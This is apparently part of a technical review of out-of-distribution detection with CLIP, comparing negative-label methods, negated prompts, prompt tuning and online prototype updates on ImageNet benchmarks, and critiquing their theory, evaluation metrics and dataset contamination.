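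Grouping creates a similar conflict. It is meant to protect a known picture that happens to match one negative label, such as a dog whose leash matches "strap". Only one of the 100 groups contains that label, so only one score drops. But if "wolf" is the only negative label that matches a picture of a wolf, one group scores 0.12, the other 99 score about 0.99, and the average is 0.98, so the wolf is protected too. With grouping, an unknown picture has to match negative labels in many groups before the system rejects it. A landscape probably does, since it can match words for hills, fields, clouds and weather. On average, grouping still helped, lowering FPR95 from 28.2% to 25.4%.

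### Why more labels should help, up to a point

Jiang and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for using many negative labels. They treat each label as a yes-or-no test, which a picture passes if it is similar enough to the label. A known picture passes each test with probability $p_1$ and an unknown one with a higher probability $p_2$. If the $M$ tests are independent, the number of passes follows a binomial distribution, with an average of $Mp_1$ for known pictures and $Mp_2$ for unknown ones. The system rejects pictures that pass too many tests.

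When $M$ is large, the binomial distribution is close to a normal one. If the threshold keeps a share $\lambda$ of the known pictures, the share of unknown pictures that the system accepts is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_\lambda\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)} - \sqrt{M}\,(p_2-p_1)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $z_\lambda$ is the point where it reaches $\lambda$ (1.645 for 95%). As $M$ grows, the term with $\sqrt{M}$ takes over and the share of accepted unknown pictures falls towards zero.

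That conclusion depends heavily on the labels being independent. For probabilities as close as $p_1 = 1\%$ and $p_2 = 2\%$, the formula gives an FPR95 of about 14% with 1,000 labels and about one in a billion with 10,000, but NegLabel with 10,000 labels actually accepts a quarter of the unknown pictures. Words such as "wolf", "coyote" and "jackal" mostly match the same pictures, so matching all three is hardly better evidence than matching one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that later labels overlap with earlier ones and may break the assumption. Their appendix extends the argument to labels with different probabilities, but still assumes independence.

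They also tested a score that only counts matches, which is the closest real equivalent of the theory. It had an AUROC of 78.1% and an FPR95 of 61.0%, so the theory explains part of why negative labels work. The full score, which compares the negative labels with the known classes, does much better.

The number of labels also has an optimum that the formula doesn't predict. The 100 WordNet words farthest from the ImageNet classes gave an AUROC of 53.2%, close to chance, because those words were also far from the unknown pictures. The AUROC peaked at 94.2% with 10,000 words and fell to 92.7% with 50,000, because the words added later are closer to the known classes and so match some known pictures too.

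### What the labels gain

The table gives FPR95 with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as known and the same four far-OOD collections as before. The last row is for a system whose negative labels are the true names of the unknown classes, which no real user would have.

| Negative labels | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 32.2% | 38.8% | 46.2% | 58.5% | 43.9% |
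| 10,000 random WordNet words | 9.1% | 28.7% | 45.1% | 55.9% | 34.7% |
| 10,000 words chosen by NegLabel | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 25.4% |
| True names of the unknown classes | 1.5% | 7.1% | 25.3% | 24.9% | 14.7% |

NegLabel averages 94.2% AUROC, compared with 90.8% for MCM. Using random words gives about half of the reduction in FPR95, and choosing words by distance gives the rest.

The largest gain is on iNaturalist, where NegLabel does almost as well as using the true names. Jiang and colleagues explain that the iNaturalist pictures in this test show plants, while ImageNet has many classes of animals and food. Plant names are far from most of the known classes, so NegLabel can use many of them. On the other three collections, the average FPR95 is still 33%.

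Even when given the true names of the unknown classes, CLIP accepts 14.7% of the unknown pictures, and about a quarter of those from Places and Textures. In these errors, CLIP matches a picture to the wrong name when the right one is available, so better words are unlikely to remove most of them. Jiang and colleagues point out that pictures in the scene collections often show things besides the labelled scene, and some of those may well be ImageNet classes.

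Part of NegLabel's advantage also comes from the wording of the prompt. The results above use the prompt "The nice dog." NegLabel's FPR95 is 36.8% with CLIP's usual "A photo of a dog." and 54.0%, worse than MCM's, with "A dark photo of a dog." Jiang and colleagues compared NegLabel's prompts on the benchmark itself but did not do the same for MCM, so the 18-point lead over MCM overstates what the negative labels contribute.

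Negative labels help much more when the known pictures come in unfamiliar styles. When the known pictures are black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes, MCM's FPR95 is 70.1% and NegLabel's is 27.4%. When they are paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions, the figures are 76.7% and 20.6%. CLIP often confuses one known class with another in such pictures, which lowers MCM's score but leaves the total over all known classes, which NegLabel uses, largely unchanged.

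The wolf example suggests that NegLabel should do worst on unknown pictures that resemble the known classes. Jiang and colleagues ran a few harder tests in which the known and unknown classes all came from ImageNet. With 100 known classes and 10 unknown ones, NegLabel accepted 40.2% of the unknown pictures, compared with 60.0% for MCM. When the same 100 known classes were tested against far-OOD pictures, NegLabel accepted only 12.8% of them.

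### Other places to find names

A larger collection of words isn't necessarily better. When Jiang and colleagues replaced WordNet with 70,000 random titles from English Wikipedia, FPR95 rose to 47.8%, slightly worse than MCM with no negative labels, and was 86.7% on textures. Only a second list of English nouns and adjectives came close to WordNet, with 30.6%, although they describe NegLabel as robust across collections of words. Many Wikipedia titles are names of people, places and works, which presumably match few ordinary photographs.

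An older method, ZOC (2022), generates new names for each picture using a captioner, a model that describes pictures, and adds them to the list of known classes. If the captioner produces "wolf" for the wolf, the list includes the right negative label without anyone having to supply it.

However, the captioner can't tell which pictures are known, so it produces extra names for those too. It may produce "dog" for a photograph of an Alaskan malamute. Because "dog" isn't on the ImageNet list but matches the picture very well, it can take most of the probability away from "Alaskan malamute". The system then rejects a known picture because of a correct description. The captioner also learned from COCO, whose everyday scenes cover only a small part of what might appear.

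Jiang and colleagues rebuilt ZOC for the full ImageNet list, using LLaVA to describe every picture and ChatGPT to remove words similar to ImageNet names. This version had an AUROC of 81.8% and an FPR95 of 85.2%, far worse than MCM. It was a reconstruction by the developers of a competing method, so the result doesn't settle how well the idea could work. But it suggests that filtering out synonyms is hard when the list has 1,000 specific names.

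Another approach accepts that some unsuitable words will remain and corrects the score for their effect. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, argue that distance between text vectors is an imperfect measure of similarity in meaning. Some words that NegLabel keeps may therefore be related to a known class, and these false negatives lower the scores of pictures from known classes.

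They treat a large collection of words as a mixture. A share $\pi$ is related to the known classes and the rest is truly negative. If $A$ stands for the average of $e^{s/\tau}$ over some set of words, where $s$ is a word's similarity to the picture, then

$$A_{\text{all}} = \pi A_{\text{related}} + (1-\pi)A_{\text{negative}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad A_{\text{negative}} = \frac{A_{\text{all}} - \pi A_{\text{related}}}{1-\pi}$$

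The right-hand side doesn't require anyone to sort the words. The method estimates $A_{\text{all}}$ from 12,000 WordNet words in the densest regions of the text space, and $A_{\text{related}}$ by adding a tiny amount of random noise to the class-name vectors. The resulting estimate of $A_{\text{negative}}$ replaces the negative labels' part of the NegLabel score.

The method lowered average FPR95 from 25.4% to 22.4% and raised AUROC from 94.2% to 94.5%. FPR95 fell most on textures, from 43.6% to 38.7%. Peng and colleagues changed both the choice of words and the formula, so the improvement may not come entirely from the correction. The correction also rests on crude assumptions. They set $\pi$ to 0.5, treating half of the words as related to a known class, and the "related" words are practically copies of the class names. Their tables omit the conjugated semantic pool, a 2024 method for the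 same task that they cite, so their claim to the best results is hard to judge.

They prove that the estimated score approaches the ideal one as the number of words grows. The error bound contains the factor $e^{3\kappa/2}$, where $\kappa$ is the number that multiplies the similarities. At a temperature of 0.01, $\kappa$ is 100, so this factor is $e^{150}$, or about $10^{65}$. That makes the bound too loose to be useful with 12,000 words, but it doesn't affect the measured improvement.

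Because the method picks words for being typical rather than distant, it could keep "wolf" on the list. It is unclear whether that helps reject pictures of wolves, since the main results cover only the four far-OOD collections. Other methods learn negative prompts from labelled pictures or update the negative labels using the pictures they process in use.

### Negative labels for object detectors

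Random negative labels have erratic effects on object detectors. When Miller and colleagues added 100 random strings to OV-DETR's list, its wrong boxes fell from 1,485,600 to 239,118 and its precision at 95% recall rose from 5.9% to 27.0%, but it also lost about 15% of its correct boxes. For ViLD, 100 random strings removed over a quarter of the wrong boxes, but precision at 95% recall fell from 7.5% to 2.7%, probably because the strings also lowered the scores of correct boxes. With 100 random vectors, Detic made no open-set errors but kept only 371 of its 14,670 correct boxes. Miller and colleagues found no feature of the detectors' design that explained these differences.

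A more deliberate method has a language model write the names. *NegAS* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) found that many of the words NegLabel takes from WordNet are meaningless as labels for objects. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the known classes and asked for common things that look similar but are different. Their program keeps a suggestion if CLIP rates it as similar to average pictures of the known classes, then ranks the suggestions by how much their meaning differs from those classes. It drops "sofa", for example, because it is a synonym for a known class. Looking for visual resemblance is the opposite of what NegLabel does, and it should make names such as "wolf" more likely to reach the list, though the ranking by meaning could still remove them.

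During training, the detector uses the negative names to give more weight to parts of the background that might contain unknown objects, and it learns to give those parts low scores for every known class. This training changes only the prompts. When the detector is in use, the negative names also affect the score of each box. Zhang and colleagues report that FPR95 fell by 11.4% on COCO and by 25.5% on OpenImages, another large collection, compared with the original detector. The training and the new score both contribute to these results, so they don't show how much the names achieve on their own.

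### Why "not a dog" doesn't work

Ordinary CLIP doesn't seem to handle negated prompts such as "a photo without a dog", which might otherwise be easier to add to the list than searching for everything that isn't a dog. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a test with a picture of a dog, a picture of a cat, and prompts for each animal with and without a negation. CLIP failed to match the pictures with the right prompts. Two pictures are too few to show how often this happens, but the result is plausible. People rarely write captions about what a picture leaves out, so CLIP has few examples from which to learn that "without" reverses the meaning of "dog".

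CLIPN adds a second text encoder to CLIP for negated sentences. The new encoder starts as a copy of CLIP's text encoder, and the original image and text encoders stay frozen. CLIPN trains on ordinary captioned pictures. For each caption, it makes a "no" version, such as "a photo without" followed by the caption, and later replaces the negating words with learned vectors.

A "no" text is wrong for the picture its caption came from and counts as right for every other picture in the batch. If $f_i$ is the vector of picture $i$, $g_j$ that of caption $j$ and $g_j^{\text{no}}$ that of its "no" version, the probability that the "no" version is right is

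$$p_{ij}^{\text{no}} = \frac{e^{f_i\cdot g_j^{\text{no}}/\tau}}{e^{f_i\cdot g_j/\tau}+e^{f_i\cdot g_j^{\text{no}}/\tau}}$$

Training lowers this probability for a picture's own caption and raises it for other captions. A second loss pushes each caption and its "no" version apart, because otherwise the copied encoder might keep encoding them as near-synonyms.

To classify a picture, CLIPN first picks the best known class in the usual way, then compares that class with its "no" version. A zebra may match "horse" better than "cat" or "dog", but the system rejects it if "a photo without a horse" matches even better. The user doesn't need to set a threshold or guess what the unknown object might be. An alternative rule uses the "no" texts to lower the probability of each known class and assigns the probability removed to an extra "unknown" class.

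In Jiang and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, CLIPN ranked between MCM and NegLabel, with an AUROC of 93.1% and an FPR95 of 31.1%. With the smaller ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, CLIPN's FPR95 rose to 40.1%, while NegLabel's was 27.9%.

CLIPN's training shares a weakness with SigLIP's. Most captions in a batch are easy to reject, so the "no" encoder sees few examples that teach it to distinguish similar classes, such as zebras and horses. The training also counts each caption as false for every picture but its own, so if two pictures in a batch both show dogs, it treats "a photo without a dog" as correct for both.

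## What is gained by learning from examples?

Pictures can show what a class looks like more precisely than its name can. They come from two sources. Before a system goes into use, someone can collect a few labelled pictures of each known class. Once in use, the system receives unlabelled pictures, some of which show unknown objects that it should reject. Only the second source contains real examples of such objects.

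### Learning the prompt

Prompt learning replaces the hand-written words around a class name with vectors learned from labelled pictures. In CoOp, the prompt for class $k$ is

$$[v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, w_k]$$

where $w_k$ stands for the class name and the other four vectors start as the word vectors for "a photo of a". Training adjusts these four so that each labelled picture gets a high softmax probability for its own class. Both encoders stay frozen. A later version, CoCoOp, adds a small network that changes the four vectors slightly for each picture.

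TipAdaptor uses labelled pictures without any training. It stores their vectors and compares each new picture with them as well as with the names. If $z$ is the new picture's vector and $z_{k,1}, \dots, z_{k,D}$ are the stored vectors for class $k$, the similarity $s_k$ becomes

$$s_k + \frac{\alpha}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} e^{-\beta(1-z\cdot z_{k,d})}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the stored pictures and $\beta$ determines how much the closest ones dominate.

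*How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (Ming and Li, 2023) tested these methods with 16 labelled images per class. The table gives average FPR95 for Caltech-101, a dataset of varied objects, against the usual four far-OOD datasets. Softmax confidence uses CLIP's own temperature of 0.01.

| Method | Highest similarity | Softmax confidence | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
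| CLIP without examples | 38.0% | 17.9% | 15.3% |
| TipAdaptor | 13.9% | 16.2% | 6.2% |
| CoOp | 8.4% | 26.7% | 6.4% |
| CoCoOp | 5.9% | 19.1% | 5.0% |

With MCM, the examples more than halve the share of unknown pictures that the model accepts. TipAdaptor does about as well as CoOp, so most of this gain seems to come from having pictures to compare with rather than from training.

MCM is the best of the three scores in every row. For narrow lists of foods, pets or cars, raw similarity again did about as well or slightly better, but those lists had little room for improvement.

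The improvement is smaller on ImageNet, where 16 pictures per class add up to 16,000. CoOp with MCM had an FPR95 of 37.7%, compared with the 42.7% that Ming and colleagues reported for MCM without examples. NegLabel reduces FPR95 much more, using dictionary words and no example pictures.

### More decisive about everything

In prompt learning, every training picture belongs to a known class, and the loss rewards only scoring the right class above the other known classes. It doesn't reward keeping scores low on unlisted objects, so a prompt that separates dogs from horses more decisively may also assign a zebra to "horse" more decisively.

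The softmax column in the table shows this. CoOp raised FPR95 from 17.9% to 26.7% on Caltech-101, from 14.1% to 23.2% for foods, and from 14.6% to 17.9% for cars. It lowered FPR95 only for pets, from 28.0% to 15.6%.

Yet Ming and Li also found that CoOp and CoCoOp moved unknown pictures slightly away from their closest class name and known pictures slightly towards theirs. This is compatible with a bias towards known classes, because softmax confidence depends on how far the best match leads the others. In an invented example, an unknown picture has similarities of 0.22, 0.20 and 0.19 before tuning and 0.20, 0.16 and 0.14 afterwards. Its best match is now worse but has a larger lead, so its confidence at a temperature of 0.01 rises from 84% to 98%. This would explain why tuning improves detection based on raw similarity but harms detection based on softmax confidence. Ren and colleagues'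 finding that CoOp spreads out the text vectors of class names gives some support to this explanation.

Qin and colleagues tune CLIP on unlabelled pictures with an incomplete list of class names. To measure the bias, they restore the missing names and calculate the share of pictures from the omitted classes that the model assigns to any of those classes.

The proposed remedy is to group the unlabelled pictures into twice as many clusters as there are listed names and use these clusters as extra classes during tuning. On a texture dataset, this raised the measure by 5 percentage points over the best existing method, and accuracy on the omitted classes by 10. Both figures compare adapted models with each other, so they show that part of the bias is avoidable but not how much of it tuning created. The test also differs from OOD detection, because the correct name is available at the end.

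### Stand-ins for unknown objects

Several methods try to counter the bias by training the model on examples it should reject. Pictures of unknown objects aren't available, so these methods need substitutes.

LoCoOp, from the same group as GL-MCM, takes its examples of unknown content from the background of the training pictures. A photograph of a dog on a beach, for instance, also contains sand and sea. Hu and colleagues describe LoCoOp as pushing the prompts for known classes away from such regions, so the prompt for "dog" should respond only to the dog.

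On ImageNet and the four far-OOD collections, LoCoOp has an FPR95 of 28.7%, compared with 35.1% for GL-MCM, which also uses image regions but needs no training. The difference is largest for textures, where FPR95 falls from 55.9% to 42.3%. LoCoOp also does somewhat better on both scene collections, but slightly worse on the wildlife pictures of iNaturalist. This pattern makes sense if the model mainly learns from backgrounds to reject things that look like backgrounds, because backgrounds contain little information about unfamiliar animals.

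NegPrompt learns its negative prompts, whereas NegLabel takes its negative labels from a dictionary. NegPrompt's FPR95 is 23.0%, slightly better than NegLabel's 25.4%. It does better on places and textures but accepts 6.3% of the iNaturalist pictures, compared with 1.9% for NegLabel.

In *Unknown Text Learning for CLIP-Based Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) learn texts for unknown classes from a few pictures of known ones. They build each text as a weighted sum of learned basis vectors, which don't have to correspond to any real word. During training, a picture of a dog has "dog" as its main target, but the unknown texts also get a small constant target instead of zero.

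The small positive target keeps the unknown texts close enough to the known pictures that they can be the best match for a picture that fits no known class well. A target of zero would push them as far as possible from all known pictures, where they might match nothing at all, like the WordNet words farthest from the ImageNet classes. Ma and colleagues also give the known classes an additional context of their own, so that learning the unknown texts interferes less with learning the known ones. They report better results than comparable methods.

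None of these stand-ins is a real unknown object, and the gains over methods without pictures are modest. The conjugated semantic pool, which makes negative labels by adding adjectives to broad categories, needs no pictures and has an FPR95 of 17.5% on the same ImageNet test, better than both LoCoOp and NegPrompt. Labelled pictures still improve accuracy on the known classes, which negative labels don't. In Ming and Li's tests on ImageNet, CoOp raised that accuracy from 68.8% to 71.6%.

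### Pictures that arrive in use

AdaNeg (2024) learns from the pictures that arrive while the system is running. It stores the vectors of pictures that look clearly unknown and uses them as extra prototypes of what to reject. Once it has stored the vector of one wolf picture, it can reject the next wolf picture by comparing their vectors, even if "wolf" isn't a negative label. The final score combines this comparison with the NegLabel score. AdaNeg lowers FPR95 from NegLabel's 25.4% to 18.9%, but hardly changes it on Places (from 35.6% to 34.3%).

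Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, observe that AdaNeg updates its pictures but keeps the same words. Their method, CoEvo, updates both. It first scores a picture by comparing it with names and stored pictures, giving the names a weight of 0.8. It then sorts the picture:

- If the picture looks clearly unknown, CoEvo stores it and adds the five dictionary words that match it best to the negative labels. A wolf might bring in "wolf" and "coyote".
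- If it looks clearly known, CoEvo stores it under its class and adds the five words that match it worst.
- If the case is unclear, nothing changes.

After the update, CoEvo scores the picture again, this time giving the stored pictures a weight of 0.8. It also uses recent scores to adjust the dividing line between known and unknown, placing it where the scores on each side vary least. Scores within a margin around the line are treated as unclear.

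CoEvo, which updates both words and pictures, had an FPR95 of 10.2% and an AUROC of 97.95%. Without these updates, its FPR95 was 25.0%. Updating only the words lowered it to 21.8%, and updating only the pictures lowered it to 17.4%. CoEvo is slower than NegLabel, processing 408 pictures per second on one graphics card compared with NegLabel's 962.

### Moving the prototypes

The online method of Hu and colleagues stores no pictures. It starts with text vectors as prototypes and moves them as pictures arrive:

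1. Each known class starts with the text vector of its name as its prototype. The text vectors of NegLabel's 10,000 negative labels serve as prototypes for unknown objects.
2. When a picture arrives, the program computes its original NegLabel score with the unchanged text vectors. A score of at least 0.95 makes the picture provisionally known, and a score of at most 0.05 makes it provisionally unknown.
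3. A provisionally known picture updates the prototypes of the known classes, and a provisionally unknown one updates the negative prototypes. A picture with a score in between updates neither.
4. The program then computes the final score with the NegLabel formula, using the current prototypes in place of the text vectors.

The update in step 3 uses CLIP's own probabilities as a substitute for labels. Let $p_y$ be the probability of class $y$ according to the text vectors and $q_y$ its probability according to the current prototypes. Working out the gradient of the loss gives the new prototype as

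$$w_y \leftarrow \text{normalise}\!\left(w_y + \frac{\rho}{\kappa\sqrt{c}}\,(p_y-q_y)\,z\right)$$

where $z$ is the picture's vector, $c$ is the number of provisionally known (or provisionally unknown) pictures so far, and normalising restores the length to 1. If the text vectors give "dog" a higher probability than the prototypes do, the "dog" prototype moves towards the picture. If they give it a lower one, it moves away.

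On ImageNet and the four far-OOD collections, this method reaches an AUROC of 97.75% and an FPR95 of 12.79%. FPR95 is 0.5% on iNaturalist, 5.0% on SUN, 17.1% on textures and 28.6% on Places. Over ten runs, the overall FPR95 had a standard deviation of 0.31 points.

These results depend partly on the test, which mixes known and unknown pictures in random order and takes the unknown ones from a single collection at a time, so the method has many similar unknown pictures to learn from. The method also needs good negative labels to start with. A version that uses only class names and learns only from provisionally known pictures had an FPR95 of 30.5%, still well below MCM's 43.9%, although its AUROC on Places was lower than MCM's.

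Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the total loss of the moving prototypes. After $N$ pictures, it exceeds the total loss of the best fixed prototypes, chosen with hindsight, by at most a constant times $\sqrt{N}$, so the average excess per picture shrinks towards zero.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The loss measures agreement with CLIP's own predictions, so prototypes can score perfectly while reproducing CLIP's mistakes. The constant is also very large. With 1,000 known classes and 50,000 pictures, its first term alone allows an average difference of about 89 per picture, while the loss can't exceed about 47. And the proof assumes that normalising two vectors never moves them farther apart. This can fail when an update has made a vector shorter than 1, which happens when a prototype moves away from a picture. The only real support for the method is its measured results,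 which don't depend on the theorem.

### What each kind of data adds

The next table puts these methods beside those that need no pictures. All results are averages for ImageNet and the four far-OOD collections.

| Data used besides the class names | Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | MCM | 90.82% | 43.93% |
| Dictionary words | NegLabel | 94.21% | 25.40% |
| Dictionary words | Conjugated semantic pool | 95.76% | 17.51% |
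| Labelled pictures of known classes | LoCoOp | 93.52% | 28.66% |
| Labelled pictures of known classes | NegPrompt | 94.81% | 23.01% |
| Dictionary words and pictures met in use | AdaNeg with NegLabel | 96.66% | 18.92% |
| Dictionary words and pictures met in use | Online prototypes | 97.75% | 12.79% |
| Dictionary words and pictures met in use | CoEvo | 97.95% | 10.22% |

More than half of the improvement from MCM to CoEvo requires no example images. How much the images add depends on which words CoEvo starts with. CoEvo lowers FPR95 by 15 points when it starts with NegLabel's words and by less than 7 when it starts with the conjugated semantic pool, though the final result is about the same (10.9%). The smaller reduction is uncertain because Tang and colleagues list the pool's own FPR95 as 17.5% in one table and 21.3% in another.

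Images encountered during use seem to provide information that words can't. CLIP accepted 14.7% of unknown images when it used the true names of the unknown classes as negative labels, and CoEvo and the online prototypes both accept fewer. A prototype made from images can capture how the image encoder represents a texture or scene, even when its name is a poor match.

The gains from different methods can also add up. Using prompts learned by another method, LAPT, lowers the online prototypes' FPR95 from 12.8% to 10.2%, but lowers NegLabel's only from 25.4% to 24.3%. All of these figures are for far-OOD images, and the methods accept many more near-OOD images.

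### When unknown inputs are rare, bunched or misjudged

A benchmark contains thousands of unknown pictures, but in actual use, only one picture in a hundred or fewer might be unknown. Tang and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by mixing ImageNet and SUN pictures in different proportions. The table gives the error rates.

| Known : unknown pictures | NegLabel | AdaNeg | CoEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
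| 1 : 100 | 23.0% | 28.0% | 17.0% |
| 1 : 10 | 20.5% | 14.0% | 6.7% |
| 1 : 1 | 21.6% | 8.0% | 5.3% |
| 10 : 1 | 25.9% | 10.1% | 5.8% |
| 100 : 1 | 19.7% | 17.4% | 14.8% |

The figures labeled FPR95 are probably the share of known pictures that the system rejects when it catches 95% of the unknown ones, not the share of unknown pictures it accepts. In the first row, which has 100 known pictures and 10,000 unknown, every figure is a whole percentage. In the last row, which has 100 unknown pictures, the unrounded figures include 14.77% and 19.69%, which are impossible as shares of 100.

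Either way, learning helps much less when known or unknown pictures are rare. CoEvo beats NegLabel by 16 points when the two are equally common, but by 5 points when one picture in 101 is unknown. With so few unknown pictures, most negative labels never get an example. In the first row, where known pictures are rare, AdaNeg does worse than NegLabel, which doesn't learn from examples.

Small differences in the table may be chance. NegLabel doesn't learn from the stream, so the mix should hardly affect it, yet its figures range from 19.7% to 25.9%. The last row uses only 100 unknown pictures, and Tang and colleagues didn't test mixes in which unknown pictures were rarer.

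They also varied the length of the stream from 90 to 90,000 pictures, with five known pictures for every four unknown ones. CoEvo's error rate was 4.0% with 90 pictures and 4.6% with 90,000, while NegLabel's was 24.0% with 90. CoEvo's low error rate with only 90 pictures is surprising, because the method should need time to learn. That result rests on about 50 known pictures, so 4.0% means two mistakes. CoEvo also handles pictures in batches of 128, so all 90 fit into one batch. It may therefore have learned from the whole stream before giving its final scores.

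Hu and colleagues varied the order of the pictures but not the proportions. The online prototypes' FPR95 was 12.8% in random order, 13.3% when all the known pictures came first, and 13.8% when all the unknown ones came first. When they ran the four unknown collections one after another without resetting the prototypes, FPR95 was between 12.6% and 13.5%, depending on the sequence. Bursts of unknown inputs therefore seem to do little harm, at least when there are thousands of them.

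However, FPR95 makes the task look easier than it would be in use, because it applies one threshold to the whole stream after every picture has a score. A running system has to accept or reject each picture as it arrives, while the prototypes and scores are still changing.

Confident mistakes are harder to rule out. The wolf in the earlier example had a NegLabel score of 0.99 once "wolf" was no longer a negative label. This is above the 0.95 threshold, so the online method would treat the wolf as provisionally known and move the "dog" prototype towards it.

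The mistake has a larger effect the earlier the wolf arrives. With the settings that Hu and colleagues use ($\rho = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.05$), the factor before $(p_y - q_y)$ is 2 for the first provisionally known picture, 0.2 for the hundredth and 0.02 for the ten-thousandth. In the three-class example, if the wolf comes first, the update raises its similarity to the "dog" prototype from 0.24 to 0.73. If it comes hundredth and the prototype hasn't moved before, the similarity rises only to 0.31. Later pictures of real dogs can move the prototype back, but in smaller steps.

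The online method always uses the original text vectors for its provisional sorting, so a misplaced prototype can't cause further pictures to be sorted wrongly. But the original score makes the same mistake with every similar wolf, and each wrongly sorted wolf moves the prototype again.

CoEvo's updates change the score it uses to sort pictures, so its errors can affect later sorting. If it misclassifies a dog in an unusual pose as an unknown object, it adds the words that best match the dog to the negative labels. These might include "hound" or "puppy", which would then count against other dogs. The margin for unclear cases is meant to prevent this, and results improved up to a point as Tang and colleagues widened it, but it doesn't help when the first classification is confidently wrong. Neither group tested its method with deliberately planted mistakes, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge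 that CoEvo's update rule may work poorly with very noisy inputs or with pictures chosen to mislead it.

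## Do good benchmark scores mean that novel inputs are caught?

Most results for negative labels and learned prototypes come from far-OOD tests. Hu and colleagues also ran several methods on the near-OOD part of the OpenOOD collection, and all of them did much worse there.

| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 60.11% | 84.77% | 79.02% | 68.54% |
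| NegLabel | 75.18% | 94.85% | 69.45% | 23.73% |
| AdaNeg with NegLabel | 76.70% | 96.43% | 67.51% | 17.31% |
| Online prototypes | 85.80% | 97.67% | 52.86% | 13.22% |

The near-OOD pictures come from two datasets, SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 1,000 classes that lie close to ImageNet's classes in the WordNet hierarchy. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) introduced NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. More than half of these classes are species, and the rest include dishes, household objects and a few scenes. The distinctions can be fine. For example, a northern elephant seal counts as unknown because ImageNet has a class for sea lions but none for elephant seals.

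Negative labels help least when unknown inputs resemble known ones. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, NegLabel raised the far-OOD AUROC from MCM's 76.0% to 89.7%, but the near-OOD AUROC stayed at about 71%. This fits the wolf example, since NegLabel picks words that are unlike the known classes. CLIP also loses its advantage on near-OOD inputs over methods that train on labelled ImageNet pictures. Five such methods in the same comparison have near-OOD AUROCs between 79.0% and 82.2%, all higher than those of NegLabel and AdaNeg.

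MCM's far-OOD FPR95 of 68.5% looks wrong. In Hu and colleagues' main table, MCM accepts 32.2% of iNaturalist pictures and 58.5% of textures. Those are two of the three far-OOD datasets here, so MCM would have to accept 115% of the third to average 68.5%. The figure presumably comes from a different setup. The near-OOD figure is more believable because De la Jara and colleagues found almost the same rate for MCM on NINCO.

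### From error rates to accepted inputs

What an FPR95 of 52.86% means for a user depends on how often unknown inputs turn up. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is unknown, and the threshold keeps 95% of the known ones, the share of accepted inputs that are unknown is

$$\frac{0.5286\,\pi}{0.5286\,\pi + 0.95\,(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are unknown. The system accepts 855 known inputs and about 53 unknown ones, so about 6% of the accepted inputs are unknown. If 500 are unknown, it accepts 475 known inputs and 264 unknown ones, so the share rises to about 36%. Without a detector, the shares would be 10% and 50%.

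The system also rejects known inputs. If 100 of 1,000 inputs are unknown, it rejects 47 of those along with 45 known ones, so nearly half of its rejections are mistakes. If only 10 are unknown, it rejects about 50 known inputs and catches 5 unknown ones.

### Known objects in the "unknown" pictures

Some of the measured errors may not be errors. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random pictures from each of the datasets commonly used as unknown inputs for ImageNet. They counted the pictures that show an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out unclear cases.

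| "Unknown" dataset | Pictures that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the labels overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the label is new but the image contains a known object, such as a plane in a picture labelled "sky". Images in the "striped" class of Textures often show zebras, and "zebra" is an ImageNet class.

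A test with such pictures can penalise the better model. One picture shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A strong classifier recognised the oranges, which are a known class, confidently enough to accept the picture, so the test counted an error. A weaker classifier mistook the flying fox for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the test counted a correct rejection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the pictures with known objects, FPR95 fell by more than half in some cases. On a dataset of species, over 85% of one strong detector's apparent errors were pictures that showed a known class.

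Bitterwolf and colleagues count a picture as known if it contains a known object anywhere, even in the background. But a user who sorts pictures by their main subject would want the system to reject the flying fox, whether or not the picture also shows oranges.

Contamination probably explains only a small part of the near-OOD errors. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked every NINCO picture, so the contamination is in SSB-hard. Without it, the online prototypes would accept about 42% of the truly unknown pictures instead of 53%, assuming that they accept 95% of the known objects in SSB-hard, that the two datasets are otherwise equally difficult, and that the near-OOD figure is the plain average of their results.

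Contamination makes the best scores on Places hard to interpret. A detector that treated the Places pictures showing a known class like ordinary ImageNet pictures would accept 95% of them, which is about 57% of the dataset. The online prototypes accept only 28.6% of the dataset, so they must reject roughly half or more of the pictures that show a known class. They may have partly learned what Places pictures look like in general, in which case a lower FPR95 on this dataset doesn't mean better detection of unknown objects.

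### Fitting a few test sets

Most papers on these methods report results on the same four far-OOD collections, so a method can improve on those collections without getting better at rejecting unknown inputs in general. Jiang and colleagues add to this risk by comparing prompts on the benchmark itself. Hu and colleagues reduce it by using the same settings in all their tests.

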